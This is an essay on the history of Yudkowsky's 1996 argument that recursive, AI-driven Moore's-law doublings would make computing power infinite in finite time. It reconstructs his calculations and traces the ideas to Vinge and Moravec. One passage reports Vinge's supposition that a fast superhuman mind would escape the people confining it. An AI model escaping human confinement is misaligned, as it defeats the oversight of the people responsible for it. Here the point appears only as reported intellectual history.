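# Yudkowsky's 1996 argument that computing power would reach infinity in finite time

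## Background: doubling times, subjective time and growth that reaches infinity

In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the power of computers would reach infinity on a definite date, within about thirty years. His argument begins with computer speed doubling at a steady pace while human engineers do the research. He supposed that AI systems would eventually take over that research and run on the computers they were improving. Each doubling of speed would then make the researchers themselves twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, then six months, then three months, and infinitely many doublings would fit within four years.

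Interest in this kind of reasoning has grown since. Economists and computer scientists now write equations for the same feedback loop, as the philosopher Toby Ord describes in an essay on the mathematics of AI that builds better AI. Leading AI companies also openly discuss having each system do more of the work of designing its successor.

Yudkowsky presented the argument to the Extropians e-mail list. The Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation, ran the list for people who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, and whose interests included life extension, nanotechnology, machine intelligence and electronic money. The institute's president, Max More, wrote in *Extropy Institute information* (1997) that the list was founded in 1991 and "boils over with lively discussion and debate". Yudkowsky was seventeen, going by the birth date of 11 September 1979 in his later post *PS*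 (1999). He announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list on 18 November in a post headed *Sites* (1996), and ten days later he summarised the argument in six numbered lines in another post, *Nanotechnology* (1996).

### Moore's law as people understood it in 1996

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, who then directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published it in 1965. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, he plotted only five points, beginning with Fairchild's first planar transistor, on a scale that turns steady doubling into a straight line. The line showed a doubling every year, and Moore extended it by a decade to forecast chips with 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every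 two years by the end of the decade.

Moore's predictions concerned the number of components on a chip, not its speed, and the 1965 version covered only the chips that were cheapest to make per component. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Ilkka Tuomi traced how the meaning changed. In the 1980s writers began to give the doubling time as 18 months. By the early 1990s they applied that figure to the power of microprocessors, and later in the decade to the computing power that a fixed sum of money would buy. Moore said he had never given the 18-month figure, and *Moore on Moore* reports that he credited it to Dave House of Intel. House had apparently combined the two-year doubling of components with the rise in clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second.

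Yudkowsky used the loose version, as nearly everyone did. His six lines start from computers that "double in power every eighteen months", and his essay starts from speed that doubles every two years. Tuomi's figures for Intel's processors give some idea of how loose this was. During the first decade of microprocessors, from 1971, the number of transistors doubled about every 22 months. After the 80386 family appeared, the doubling time was nearer 33 months, and across the Pentium families of the 1990s it was about 54 months. Instructions executed per second, a rough measure of speed, doubled in somewhat more than three years. Clock speeds in desktop computers grew only about fourfold in the first decade of Tuomi's data.

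Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is a little over fourteen doublings in 29 years, or one every 24 or 25 months, so Moore's two-year figure was accurate over the long run, although the pace varied. The 18-month figure was far less accurate, since doubling at that rate from 1971 would have put well over a billion transistors on a processor in 2000. Tuomi's conclusion that Moore's law "never was valid" is therefore harsher than these counts justify. Growth in speed is harder to assess, because one instruction may handle a single bit of data or a great many, and Tuomi doubted that any single measure of computing power existed.

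The difference between transistor counts and speed matters a good deal to the 1996 argument, because an AI doing research thinks as fast as the machine runs its program. A chip with twice the transistors doesn't necessarily run a given program twice as fast. In 1998 Intel sold one version of its 300 MHz Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors and, a couple of months later, another with 19 million. The extra transistors were memory, which was useful but didn't make the chip two and a half times as fast.

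### Subjective time

Subjective time is time measured by how much thinking a mind does. A mind that runs twice as fast as a human one lives through two subjective years in one calendar year. The essay *What about the Singularity?* gives an extreme hypothetical case, in which researchers have built a human-level AI that runs a million times as fast as a person. They leave the laboratory on Friday and come back 72 hours later. For the machine, 72 million hours have passed, or more than 8,200 years.

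The essay adds, as a joke, that the machine has more than likely gone insane from boredom in the meantime. The joke is a useful reminder that subjective years measure only how much time there was for thinking, not what the thinking achieved.

Yudkowsky restated Moore's law in subjective time. The second of his six lines adds one word to the first, so that computers double in power every eighteen *subjective* months. For human engineers the extra word changes nothing, because their subjective months are calendar months. For AI researchers who run at twice human speed, eighteen subjective months take nine calendar months, and at four times human speed, four and a half.

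### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. The quantity becomes enormous but is still finite on any given date. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks fast enough for the quantity to reach infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The table compares the two, with both starting at a speed of 1 and first doubling after two years.

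| Doubling | Speed reached | Exponential: years since start | Hyperbolic: wait for this doubling (years) | Hyperbolic: years since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3rd | 8 | 6 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4th | 16 | 8 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 10th | 1,024 | 20 | 0.004 | 3.996 |
| 20th | 1,048,576 | 40 | 0.000004 | 3.999996 |

The shrinking waits add up to four years because each wait takes exactly half of the time that remains. The first wait uses two of the four years and leaves two, the second uses one and leaves one, and the third uses half a year and leaves half a year. The running total therefore gets arbitrarily close to four years but never passes it. About two minutes remain after the twentieth doubling, and the infinitely many later doublings all fall within them. If the first wait is eighteen months, the same subtraction starts from three years, which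 is the figure in Yudkowsky's six lines.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Socio-technological Singularity* gives a test for hyperbolic growth, which is to divide 1 by the growing quantity and see whether the results fall on a straight line over time. One divided by the computing speed is 1 at the start, 1/2 after two years, 1/4 after three and 1/8 after three and a half. These points lie on a straight line that falls by 0.25 each year and reaches zero at year four, where the speed would have to be 1 divided by 0.

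Another way to tell the two apart is to ask how fast a quantity grows once it has become larger. Write *x* for the quantity and *dx/dt* for its rate of growth. Exponential growth follows the rule

*dx/dt* = *kx*,

where *k* is a constant, so that twice the quantity grows at twice the rate. Ord sets beside this the more general rule

*dx/dt* = *kx*^*p*,

which economists often use. When the power *p* is exactly 1 the growth is exponential, and with any power above 1 it is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a finite time. The smooth curve through the hyperbolic figures in the table has *p* = 2 and *k* = 1/4. Each time the speed doubles, its rate of growth goes up fourfold: the step to the next doubling is twice as large, and the researchers cross it in half the time.

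Some real quantities grow hyperbolically for a while. ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013) gives the example of the human population in the second millennium, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. A teaching page from the Mathematical Association of America derives the finite date at which one such model makes the population infinite, which the paper behind the model called Doomsday. Principia Cybernetica Web extends the historical trend to about 2035, but notes that population growth has already begun to slow. A quantity can therefore follow a hyperbola for centuries and still leave it well before the date at which the formula gives an infinite value. A good fit to past data is weak evidence about the last stretch of the curve, where nearly all of the growth occurs.

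### Three meanings of "singularity", and Good's intelligence explosion

Writers on technology took the word "singularity" from mathematics and have since given it several meanings. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine, three of which matter here.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which the value of a formula becomes infinite, such as year four in the table. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used the word to mean a limit to prediction. He wrote that once technology creates minds greater than ours, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Some people mean only that technology is changing very fast. Vinge thought the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in roughly this way in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. The conversation was about progress so rapid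 that human affairs "as we know them, could not continue".

None of these implies the others. Exponential growth can bring very rapid change without any infinity. A single superhuman mind might make the future unpredictable even if computers never got any faster. The meanings can also conflict, as Yudkowsky pointed out in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which supported his work. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like is making the kind of forecast that Vinge's meaning rules out. In the same essay, Yudkowsky complained of people who mashed the different ideas into "Singularity paste".

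Yudkowsky's own posts of 1996 also mixed different senses of "Singularity". His six-line argument ends with computing power going to infinity, but in announcing the essay he promised to bring home the "utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". Hal Finney (1996), a fellow subscriber, replied on the list on 30 November. He took the word to mean runaway intelligence and credited Vinge with it.

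Hardly anyone defends the infinity as a literal prediction. Sandberg wrote that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, and he regretted that the word had led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Ord is unsure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use such models typically expect them to stop matching the world before the date when they reach infinity, perhaps after a very large rise. Critics are right that nothing physical is infinite, but that doesn't settle how far up the curve a real process might go.

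Finney's "runaway intelligence" is close to an older idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a still better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky's doubling argument requires only machines that think as well as human researchers, and faster after every doubling. It describes an explosion in speed and, unlike Good's argument, yields a date, because it uses a doubling time from Moore's law.

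## The argument as Yudkowsky stated it, 1996 to 2001

Yudkowsky brought up the doubling argument during a dispute about intelligence. He had written to the Extropians list that a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter beings, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". He called such beings Powers, and asked how anyone could imagine them stopping at an intermediate level. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this depends on how fast the task gets harder. If the difficulty rises quickly enough, smarter beings will take longer to make the next improvement than their predecessors took to make the last one, and Hanson thought people knew far too little to rule that out.

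Yudkowsky replied in four short lines on 16 November 1996. He wrote that computer power doubles every two years, that it doubles every two *subjective* years, and that it goes to infinity four years after "computer researchers", meaning computers that do research, reach human equivalence. He then gave the mathematical name for this, a singularity. He added that nobody needs extra smartness to outrun a task, however the task scales up, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law".

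If the second line is true, he was right about that. Each doubling gives the AIs two subjective years of thinking time, and infinitely many doublings fit into the four calendar years, so their thinking time is unlimited. They would finish a problem that takes a million subjective years during the 500,000th doubling. But Hanson's question about rising difficulty also applies to the task of doubling computer speed. Yudkowsky's second line settles that question by fixing the work at two subjective years for every doubling, and Hanson wrote back the next day to ask for an argument for that line.

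### The six lines of 28 November 1996

Yudkowsky announced "Staring into the Singularity" on 18 November with a description that left out the doubling argument. Ten days later he included the argument in an open letter to someone who had praised nanotechnology in an interview with *Fortune*. He wrote that "human history ends in less than thirty years", but also called the reasoning "totally implausible".

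The first three of the six lines repeat the reply to Hanson with a doubling time of eighteen months instead of two years. In the other three, Yudkowsky says that the human brain needs about 10^17 operations per second and that current computing power is 10^12, and concludes that the singularity will come in approximately 2025. He did not show his working, so the following steps are a reconstruction.

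1. The brain's figure is 10^17 ÷ 10^12 = 100,000 times the computer's.
2. Doubling 16.6 times multiplies a quantity by 100,000, since log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6.
3. At eighteen months each, 16.6 doublings take 24.9 years, which leads from November 1996 to the autumn of 2021.
4. Three more years, with AIs now doing the research, lead to the autumn of 2024, or roughly 2025.

The shrinking waits always add up to twice the first doubling time, so they total three years here, with eighteen-month doublings, and four in the reply to Hanson, with two-year doublings. The doubling time matters far more before AIs take over, when growth is still ordinary exponential growth. With two-year doublings, the same 16.6 doublings take 33 years, and computers match the brain in early 2030. The infinity then arrives in early 2034, about nine years later than with eighteen-month doublings, and eight of those nine years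 come from the period before AIs take over. If the true figure for the brain were ten times higher than estimated, the infinity would arrive five years later at the eighteen-month pace.

The date also depends on software, which the six lines do not mention. The third line is about computers that match human *researchers*, while the fourth gives a number of operations per second. A machine could reach that speed without having a program capable of research. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers thought software was the biggest bottleneck to AI, and concluded that hardware trends were not a good guide to when it would arrive. His objection applies to the year 2025 but does not affect the three-year wait, which begins whenever the AIs become good enough.

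### The essay passage that Hanson quoted in 1998

The essay contained a longer version of the argument. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, quoted it to the list on 18 September, with many omissions, and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He gave the essay's original web address, which Yudkowsky had put under his posts in December 1996, rather than the newer one Yudkowsky was using by September 1998. The quoted wording may therefore date from the first version, although Yudkowsky could have edited the page in the meantime.

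The passage has two projections. In the first, computing power stays finite. Humans go on doing all the research, and computer performance doubles every couple of years, which Yudkowsky called the rate of "progress according to mortals". Computers reach human equivalence around 2035. After that, the planet's computing power is the number of humans plus the number of computers, and ten years later the humans are a vanishing part of the total. At two years per doubling, the computers' contribution would grow about 32-fold in those ten years, even if nobody built any more machines.

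Yudkowsky then called this projection very pessimistic because it leaves the computers out of the research. In the second projection, a group of human-equivalent computers spends two years doubling computer speeds. The next doubling takes another two subjective years, which is one year "in human terms", and the one after that takes six months. All the remaining doublings happen in the next six months, so computing power becomes infinite after four years in total. Counting from 2035 gives 2039, a date that does not appear in Hanson's quotation.

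He considered even the second projection fairly pessimistic, because it assumes that only the speed of thought improves, not its quality. In that respect the essay is consistent with the reply to Hanson, where speed alone was supposed to be enough.

The essay's date of 2035 is about thirteen years later than the autumn of 2021, when computers would match the brain by the figures in the six lines. The slower doubling time accounts for about eight of those years. The rest must come from a wider gap between computers and brains. If Yudkowsky counted from late 1996, 2035 allows 19 two-year doublings, a factor of about 500,000, compared with 100,000 in the letter. Hanson left out the operations-per-second figure that would settle this.

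### The later version and the date 2021

Yudkowsky kept revising the essay. In *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, dated 27 May 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) begins by asking what happens to the two-year doubling of computing speeds once "computer-based AIs are doing the research". In October 2005, Laurel Papworth copied an opening that begins with the same question onto her blog, in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005). The first three lines of that opening differ only in the doubling time, which is "two years", then "two years of work", then "two subjective years of work".

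The AIs' speed then doubles two years after they reach human equivalence, and again one year later. The intervals shrink to six months, three months and a month and a half, and the sequence ends with the word "Singularity". The opening doesn't mention infinity, and it uses "speed" where the two lists of November 1996 use "power". "Speed" suits the argument better, since the researchers gain only if their own programs run faster.

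Yudkowsky wrote that with then-current computing speeds, the then-current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, "the numbers match in: 2021". Taken literally, this means that computers would match the brain's speed in 2021, making it the year of human equivalence. The doublings, each shorter than the last, would then end in 2025.

Chalmers quoted the later wording but dated it to 1996, and listed Yudkowsky as predicting a singularity by 2021. The essay did first appear in 1996, but the date in that November's letter was 2025, and both November lists lack the words "of work". The mix-up is understandable, because the letter's figures also put the match with the brain in 2021. Yudkowsky may have kept those figures, in which case he must also have kept the eighteen-month doubling time, even though the opening begins with two years.

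The table sets the four statements side by side. Years marked with an asterisk are reconstructions.

| Statement | First doubling time | Human equivalence | Wait until infinity | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to Hanson, 16 November 1996 | 2 years | no date | 4 years | no date |
| Six lines, 28 November 1996 | 18 months | 2021* | 3 years | about 2025 |
| Essay passage, as Hanson quoted it in 1998 | 2 years | about 2035 | 4 years | 2039* |
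| Later version, as Papworth copied it in 2005 | 2 years | 2021 | 4 years* | 2025* |

### The premises, and the step without an argument

Together, the four statements give the following argument. Yudkowsky never set it out in this form, and he left readers to supply the fifth and sixth premises.

1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. Researchers bring about each doubling, and it takes them two years of work.
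3. What counts is the researchers' subjective time, so those who think twice as fast do two years of work in one calendar year.
4. At some point AIs reach human equivalence and take over the research.
5. The AIs run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of their thinking.
6. Two subjective years of work are enough for every later doubling, without end.
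7. Therefore computing speed goes to infinity four calendar years after human equivalence.

The conclusion follows if all six premises are true. The first is the loose version of Moore's law that most people accepted at the time, and the fourth and fifth describe the situation the argument is about. The weak point is the move from "two years" to "two years of work" to "two subjective years of work". In November 1996 Yudkowsky made this move in one step by adding the word "subjective". The later version adds an intermediate line, which makes the move easier to see but gives no reason for it.

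Yudkowsky's only support for the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of work is a remark in the essay passage. He wrote that computer speeds double because researchers and technicians find ways to make them faster, and not because of "some inexorable physical law". This is a good reason to believe that doublings take work, but not that each takes the *same amount*. Suppose that 1,000 engineers achieved one doubling in two years and 2,000 engineers achieved the next, also in two years. Speeds would have doubled on a regular schedule, as in Moore's law, while the work per doubling rose from 2,000 engineer-years to 4,000. We couldn't tell from a record of dates and speeds whether the work had risen like this or stayed constant.

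Adding "subjective" also assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. Engineers also wait for factories to make chips, and thinking faster doesn't shorten that wait in calendar time. Human engineers all think at about the same speed, so a year of thinking and a year of waiting look the same in the record.

The step became harder to notice as the argument spread. In late November 1996 Yudkowsky proposed that the list's members write an outline for a letter or pamphlet to introduce newcomers to the singularity. He argued, in a passage that Finney quoted on the 30th, that the idea would spread faster than Extropian culture because it was smaller and "easier to remember". The next day a subscriber who signed as Twirlip of Greymist quoted an outline from the same thread. Its first item presents the argument's most doubtful premise, that computers double in power every two subjective years,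 as if it were an observed fact.

### The passage's place in the essay

Most of "Staring into the Singularity" was about what Yudkowsky described to the list as "the futility of discussing Life After Singularity", since, he said, beings smarter than humans would be incomprehensible to us. The essay also contained what he called the Interim Meaning of Life, which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

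Yudkowsky quoted some of the essay's central definitions to the list on 3 December 1996. He defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He used the term "Perceptual Transcend" for an imagined change that makes everything a mind could previously invent obvious to it. A mind one such change beyond the present human level would take in all human knowledge at once, as people take in a picture. Yudkowsky counted that as a singularity "for all intents and purposes", whether or not anything became infinite.

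Computing power connects the two parts of the essay. A Perceptual Transcend seemed "fairly easy to engineer" to Yudkowsky, given an enormous amount of computing power, and the doubling argument implies an unlimited amount soon after human equivalence. His main claim requires only enough to build a mind that humans can't follow, which a long but finite run of doublings might provide. Replying to Hanson in 1998, Yudkowsky described the passage as an introduction to explosive growth and positive feedback, not a technical argument for them.

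Yudkowsky had been unable to work out the meaning of life, so his Interim Meaning of Life was to reach minds that could. On that view, every year of delay is a loss. The doubling argument gave him a date to beat, the year to expect if computing continued at its usual pace. In the later version, he gives the figure of 2021 and adds that he would personally "like to do it sooner". By then he had also written *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which set out the technologies and resources required and proposed an institution to do the work.

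Yudkowsky later changed his account of how this would happen. In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he described an AI that gets smarter mainly by rewriting its own program. The AI has to wait months for Moore's law to deliver faster hardware, until it is intelligent enough to advance the technology itself. He listed three views of where the process ends. It might go on forever, reach infinity after a finite time, as the 1996 lists had concluded, or die out at a level unimaginably far above human intelligence.

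### The *Singularitarian FAQ*

Other people kept teaching the hardware version. In the undated *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, Gordon Worley used the doubling argument to explain what "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the singularity, were working towards. He wrote that language took millions of years to develop, the printing press a few more millennia, digital computers a few centuries and the internet a couple of decades. From this he extrapolated to a time when progress takes essentially no time.

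Worley expected readers to object to this, so he added a mechanism. Programmers write a generally intelligent AI and teach it to design processors. The AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own and moves onto it. It then designs another, twice as fast again, in half the time, and so on.

Worley's version replaces the research community of the 1996 versions with a single AI and drops Moore's law. Without Moore's law, the argument has no figure for how long the first design takes. The whole infinite series takes twice that long, so if the first design takes ten years, the series takes twenty. The argument therefore can't produce a date, and the dates Worley reports are the Singularitarians' own opinions, which range from the present to about 2030. Worley keeps the doubtful premise that the second design takes as much work as the first, and gives no more reason for it than Yudkowsky did.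 He accounts for manufacturing the processors only with the phrase "with the assistance of nanotechnology".

Worley thought the key to the singularity was software rather than hardware. Yet he explained the idea to newcomers with a loop in which only the AI's processor improves, not its program.

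## What the argument took from Vinge and Moravec

Yudkowsky gave his own account of where the ideas came from in a letter published in March 2000 by *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine. He credited Vinge with first using "singularity" in speculation about the future. He wrote that "others" had then tried to calculate when it would come, most famously by comparing Moore's law with an estimate of the brain's processing power. He counted himself among those who had "half-seriously speculated" that the growth goes to infinity. His earlier reply to Hanson, on 16 November 1996, had named neither Vinge nor the roboticist Hans Moravec.

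The letter is good evidence that Yudkowsky's argument drew on Vinge. It is weaker evidence that the argument drew on Moravec, because the description fits his work but Yudkowsky did not name him. The letter is also a recollection from more than three years after the essay, and by then Yudkowsky was telling readers that the word did not really mean infinity.

### The word, the feedback loop and the dates in Vinge

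Yudkowsky traced the word "singularity" to a passage in Vinge's book *True Names and Other Dangers*. Vinge had tried to write fiction by extrapolating technology in a straightforward way, and had trouble describing beings more intelligent than himself. He wrote that creating such beings would bring history to a kind of singularity, where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

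According to Yudkowsky's letter, Vinge was thinking of the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics stop working. Physicists call that point a singularity because gravitational forces there tend to infinity. So when Yudkowsky told Hanson that his result was "mathematically" a singularity, he was using Vinge's word in its older sense of a point where a quantity tends to infinity.

Vinge's 1993 essay also contains the feedback loop. Vinge argued that progress will be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and will probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Yudkowsky made nearly the same claim to Hanson before he turned to computing speed. In the 2000 letter he also credited Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* with showing that enhanced minds are better at enhancing intelligence. The evidence that he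 took the loop from Vinge is therefore almost as good as the evidence that he took the word from him.

It is less clear where Yudkowsky got the idea of a mind that is merely faster than a human one. Vinge's essay describes such a mind, which he called "weak superhumanity". He asked readers to imagine being the prisoners of masters who thought a million times more slowly, and he had little doubt that the prisoners would find a way to escape within some years of their own time. He guessed that such a mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed is tens of thousands of subjective years.

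Vinge used the example only to argue that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined. He thought speed was a poor guide to what would come later, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would reach any human insight. Yudkowsky's doubling argument needs only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-level mind that runs faster.

Yudkowsky could have learned about subjective time from someone other than Vinge, because the idea was common on the Extropians list. In 1998 he called "a billion years of subjective time" an "old standby". On 30 November 1996 Finney pointed out that if everyone thinks and lives ten times as fast, progress is ten times faster by the clock but no faster for the people living through it. Likewise, Yudkowsky's AIs double the speed of computers every two years of their own subjective time, for ever, and computing power reaches infinity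 in finite time only when measured in human years.

Vinge also connected machine intelligence with progress in hardware, but he thought Moore's law would need more and more automation just to continue. If AI turned out to be impossible, or if the brain were far more powerful than most people believed, he expected hardware improvement to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work that further improvement required. Yudkowsky assumed instead that human engineers could keep Moore's law going by themselves until AIs arrived to speed it up.

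The similar dates don't show that Yudkowsky borrowed from Vinge. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky's 2025 falls inside that window, but the essay's date for human equivalence, about 2035, falls outside it. Both men were extending the same hardware trend, which is enough to explain the overlap. Yudkowsky's six lines also allow no time for the software delays Vinge expected. Vinge thought there would be many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

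### Whether Vinge had an infinity before 1996

Vinge gave no rule for how quickly his time scale shrinks, and steps that keep getting shorter don't necessarily add up to a finite time. He also described the coming change as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Taken literally, the phrase rules out a finite-time singularity, because exponential growth is finite on every date, but people often use "exponential" loosely, so the phrase alone proves little. Vinge placed a limit to prediction at the end of the process and compared it to an opaque wall that science-fiction writers felt across the future.

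Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* gives a date for the singularity but apparently doesn't involve infinity. Finney, who thought the word "singularity" came from this book rather than *True Names*, described the novel's singularity as largely the creation of a group mind. The Australian science-fiction writer Damien Broderick wrote in *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001) that Vinge had a plague war delay progress so that civilisation would last long enough for his plot, and that the singularity still came shortly after 2210. In the afterword, Vinge told his readers that without such a war they would understand the singularity by living through it.

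Vinge came closest to Yudkowsky's series in a talk to computer professionals in San Diego in February 1995. Broderick reports that Vinge imagined people building a machine as intelligent as a human and asked, "What do you build five months after that!" He then asked what the machine itself would build five months later. Five months is much shorter than the usual doubling time, and the machine is now doing the building. But Vinge mentioned only that one interval and did not say the next would be shorter by any particular amount.

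Broderick's account continues with a machine whose speed doubles "every eighteen months or much faster". That wording is Broderick's and was published after Yudkowsky's essay, so it is poor evidence of what Vinge said in 1995. Other parts of the talk don't fit with computing power becoming infinite. Vinge told the audience that exponential growth in any single technology eventually levels off, and that a long trend is usually a series of such curves, with a new one taking over as the last one flattens. He expected the computing trend to last another three decades. He also joked about a "2014 Club" of enthusiasts who had fixed the singularity for 13 May 2014, though no quantity becomes infinite on that date.

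### Moravec's way of turning a retina into a date

Moravec worked on computer vision at Stanford in the 1970s, and decided that AI researchers were making so little progress because their computers were far too slow. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, estimated that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations, such as filtering, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took at least 160 seconds to do one such operation, which made it about 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec thought that electronics could close a millionfold gap in ten years, partly because manufacturers could already build much more powerful machines than AI researchers were using.

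Moravec later based the comparison on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina unusually well, and robot-vision programs do a similar job. He used this method in *Mind Children* (1988) and in the 1995 talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, so it was public before Yudkowsky wrote. Moravec stated it most clearly in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), which came slightly too late for Yudkowsky to have used. He reasoned as follows.

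1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in each image, and handles about ten images a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
5. Matching the brain therefore takes about 10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second.

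The second step is the method's strength, because Moravec measured how much computing a working program needs to get the same result as the retina instead of guessing what a neuron does. The estimate could go badly wrong in scaling from the retina to the brain. He compared their volumes, but by his own figures the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neurons instead gives 10^12, and by that measure the largest supercomputers of the time had already matched the brain. Volume may be the better guide, since it allows for the connections between neurons as well as their number. Still, the choice changes the result by a factor of 100, or ten years at eighteen months per doubling.

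Moravec supported the higher figure with an example from chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded about as plausible. The example shows that the estimate isn't absurd, but it does little to confirm it.

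Moravec estimated when human-level AI would arrive by extending the trend in computer prices. In November 1999 Finney quoted the forecast in *Mind Children* that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power for human-level AI before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. That 10,000-fold drop in price requires about 13.3 halvings, which take twenty years at eighteen months each. In 1998 Moravec expected cheap machines of this kind in the 2020s.

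Yudkowsky's six lines use the same method. He later referred to "others", so he knew people had done this before. Moravec is the most likely source, but Yudkowsky could have learned the method without reading him, because Vinge's essay mentions Moravec's estimate. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's hardware. The 25 years in Yudkowsky's calculation are near the middle of that range.

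His later remarks about Moravec don't settle the matter. He knew of Moravec by September 1998, when Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky was alone on the list in defending explosive growth and Yudkowsky replied by naming Moravec as a fellow "Strong Singularitarian". Vinge, by contrast, listed Moravec's book *Robot* under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years, in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005). Much later, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) retold the argument of *Mind Children* as a dialogue with an imaginary Moravec. The subtitle, "The Trick That Never Works", refers to getting a date for AI from a figure for the brain, which Yudkowsky had done himself in 1996.

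The method also requires the trend to last a long time. Yudkowsky's calculation extends Moore's law for 25 years before any AI contributes to the research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that the law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

### The figure of 10^17

Yudkowsky put the brain at 10^17 operations per second, a figure he did not take from Moravec's *Mind Children*. By Yudkowsky's account, that book's estimate was 10^13, which is 10,000 times lower. At eighteen months per doubling, computing power would take about twenty years to grow by that factor. The table shows how the six lines change if only the brain figure changes.

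| Brain figure (operations per second) | Years for computers to rise from 10^12 | Computers match the brain | Infinity, three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (*Mind Children*, 1988) | 5 | late 2001 | late 2004 |
| 10^14 (Moravec, 1998) | 10 | late 2006 | late 2009 |
| 10^17 (Yudkowsky, 1996) | 25 | late 2021 | late 2024 |

With the 1988 figure, Yudkowsky would have been announcing the end of human history within about eight years.

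He did not explain where 10^17 came from, but it can be calculated from two figures for the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion (10^14) synapses, the connections between neurons, and a neuron can fire up to about 1,000 (10^3) times a second. If each synapse performs one operation each time the neuron fires, the total is 10^14 × 10^3 = 10^17 operations per second. Both figures appear in Moravec's 1998 paper, which is too late to be the source, but neither was his own discovery. This origin is a guess, but it would explain why the estimate was so far from Moravec's, because the calculation counts every signal in the brain at its maximum rate. Moravec estimated how much computing an efficient program would need to do the same job. He allowed only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron and admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real one.

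Yudkowsky's argument starts from a figure of 10^12. According to Moravec, only the most powerful supercomputers of the late 1990s, which cost tens of millions of dollars, could do a few times 10^12 instructions per second. He doubted that anyone would use such a machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", and expected AI to come only with machines that cost about $1,000. By that standard, Yudkowsky's date for matching the brain would be some twenty years too early. But the standard is probably too strict for this argument, because a computer that could do a chip designer's work, and would soon do it twice as fast, would be worth much more than $1,000 to a chip company.

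Yudkowsky may have taken the essay's other date, 2035 for human equivalence, from someone else. In his 2000 letter, he gave 2035 as the result of the "most famous projection" by others, and called it obsolete. If the essay repeated that projection, the date depends on another person's doubling time and estimate of the brain's computing power, so it doesn't need to be reconciled with the six lines. Moravec isn't an obvious source, since he forecast human equivalence before 2010 for a supercomputer and by 2030 for a personal computer.

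### What was already in circulation

Seven months before Yudkowsky's post, Dan Clemmensen, another contributor to the Extropians list, had described a very similar runaway. In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen (1996) began with the mathematical meaning of "singularity" and gave the example of 1/*x*, which goes to infinity as *x* approaches zero. He argued that technical progress feeds on itself and will at some point change from exponential to "hyper-exponential". He wrote that this is not a mathematical singularity, but that progress will become so fast that "there is no effective difference". Clemmensen later lost the paper, but Broderick had kept a copy and posted it to another mailing list in 2002.

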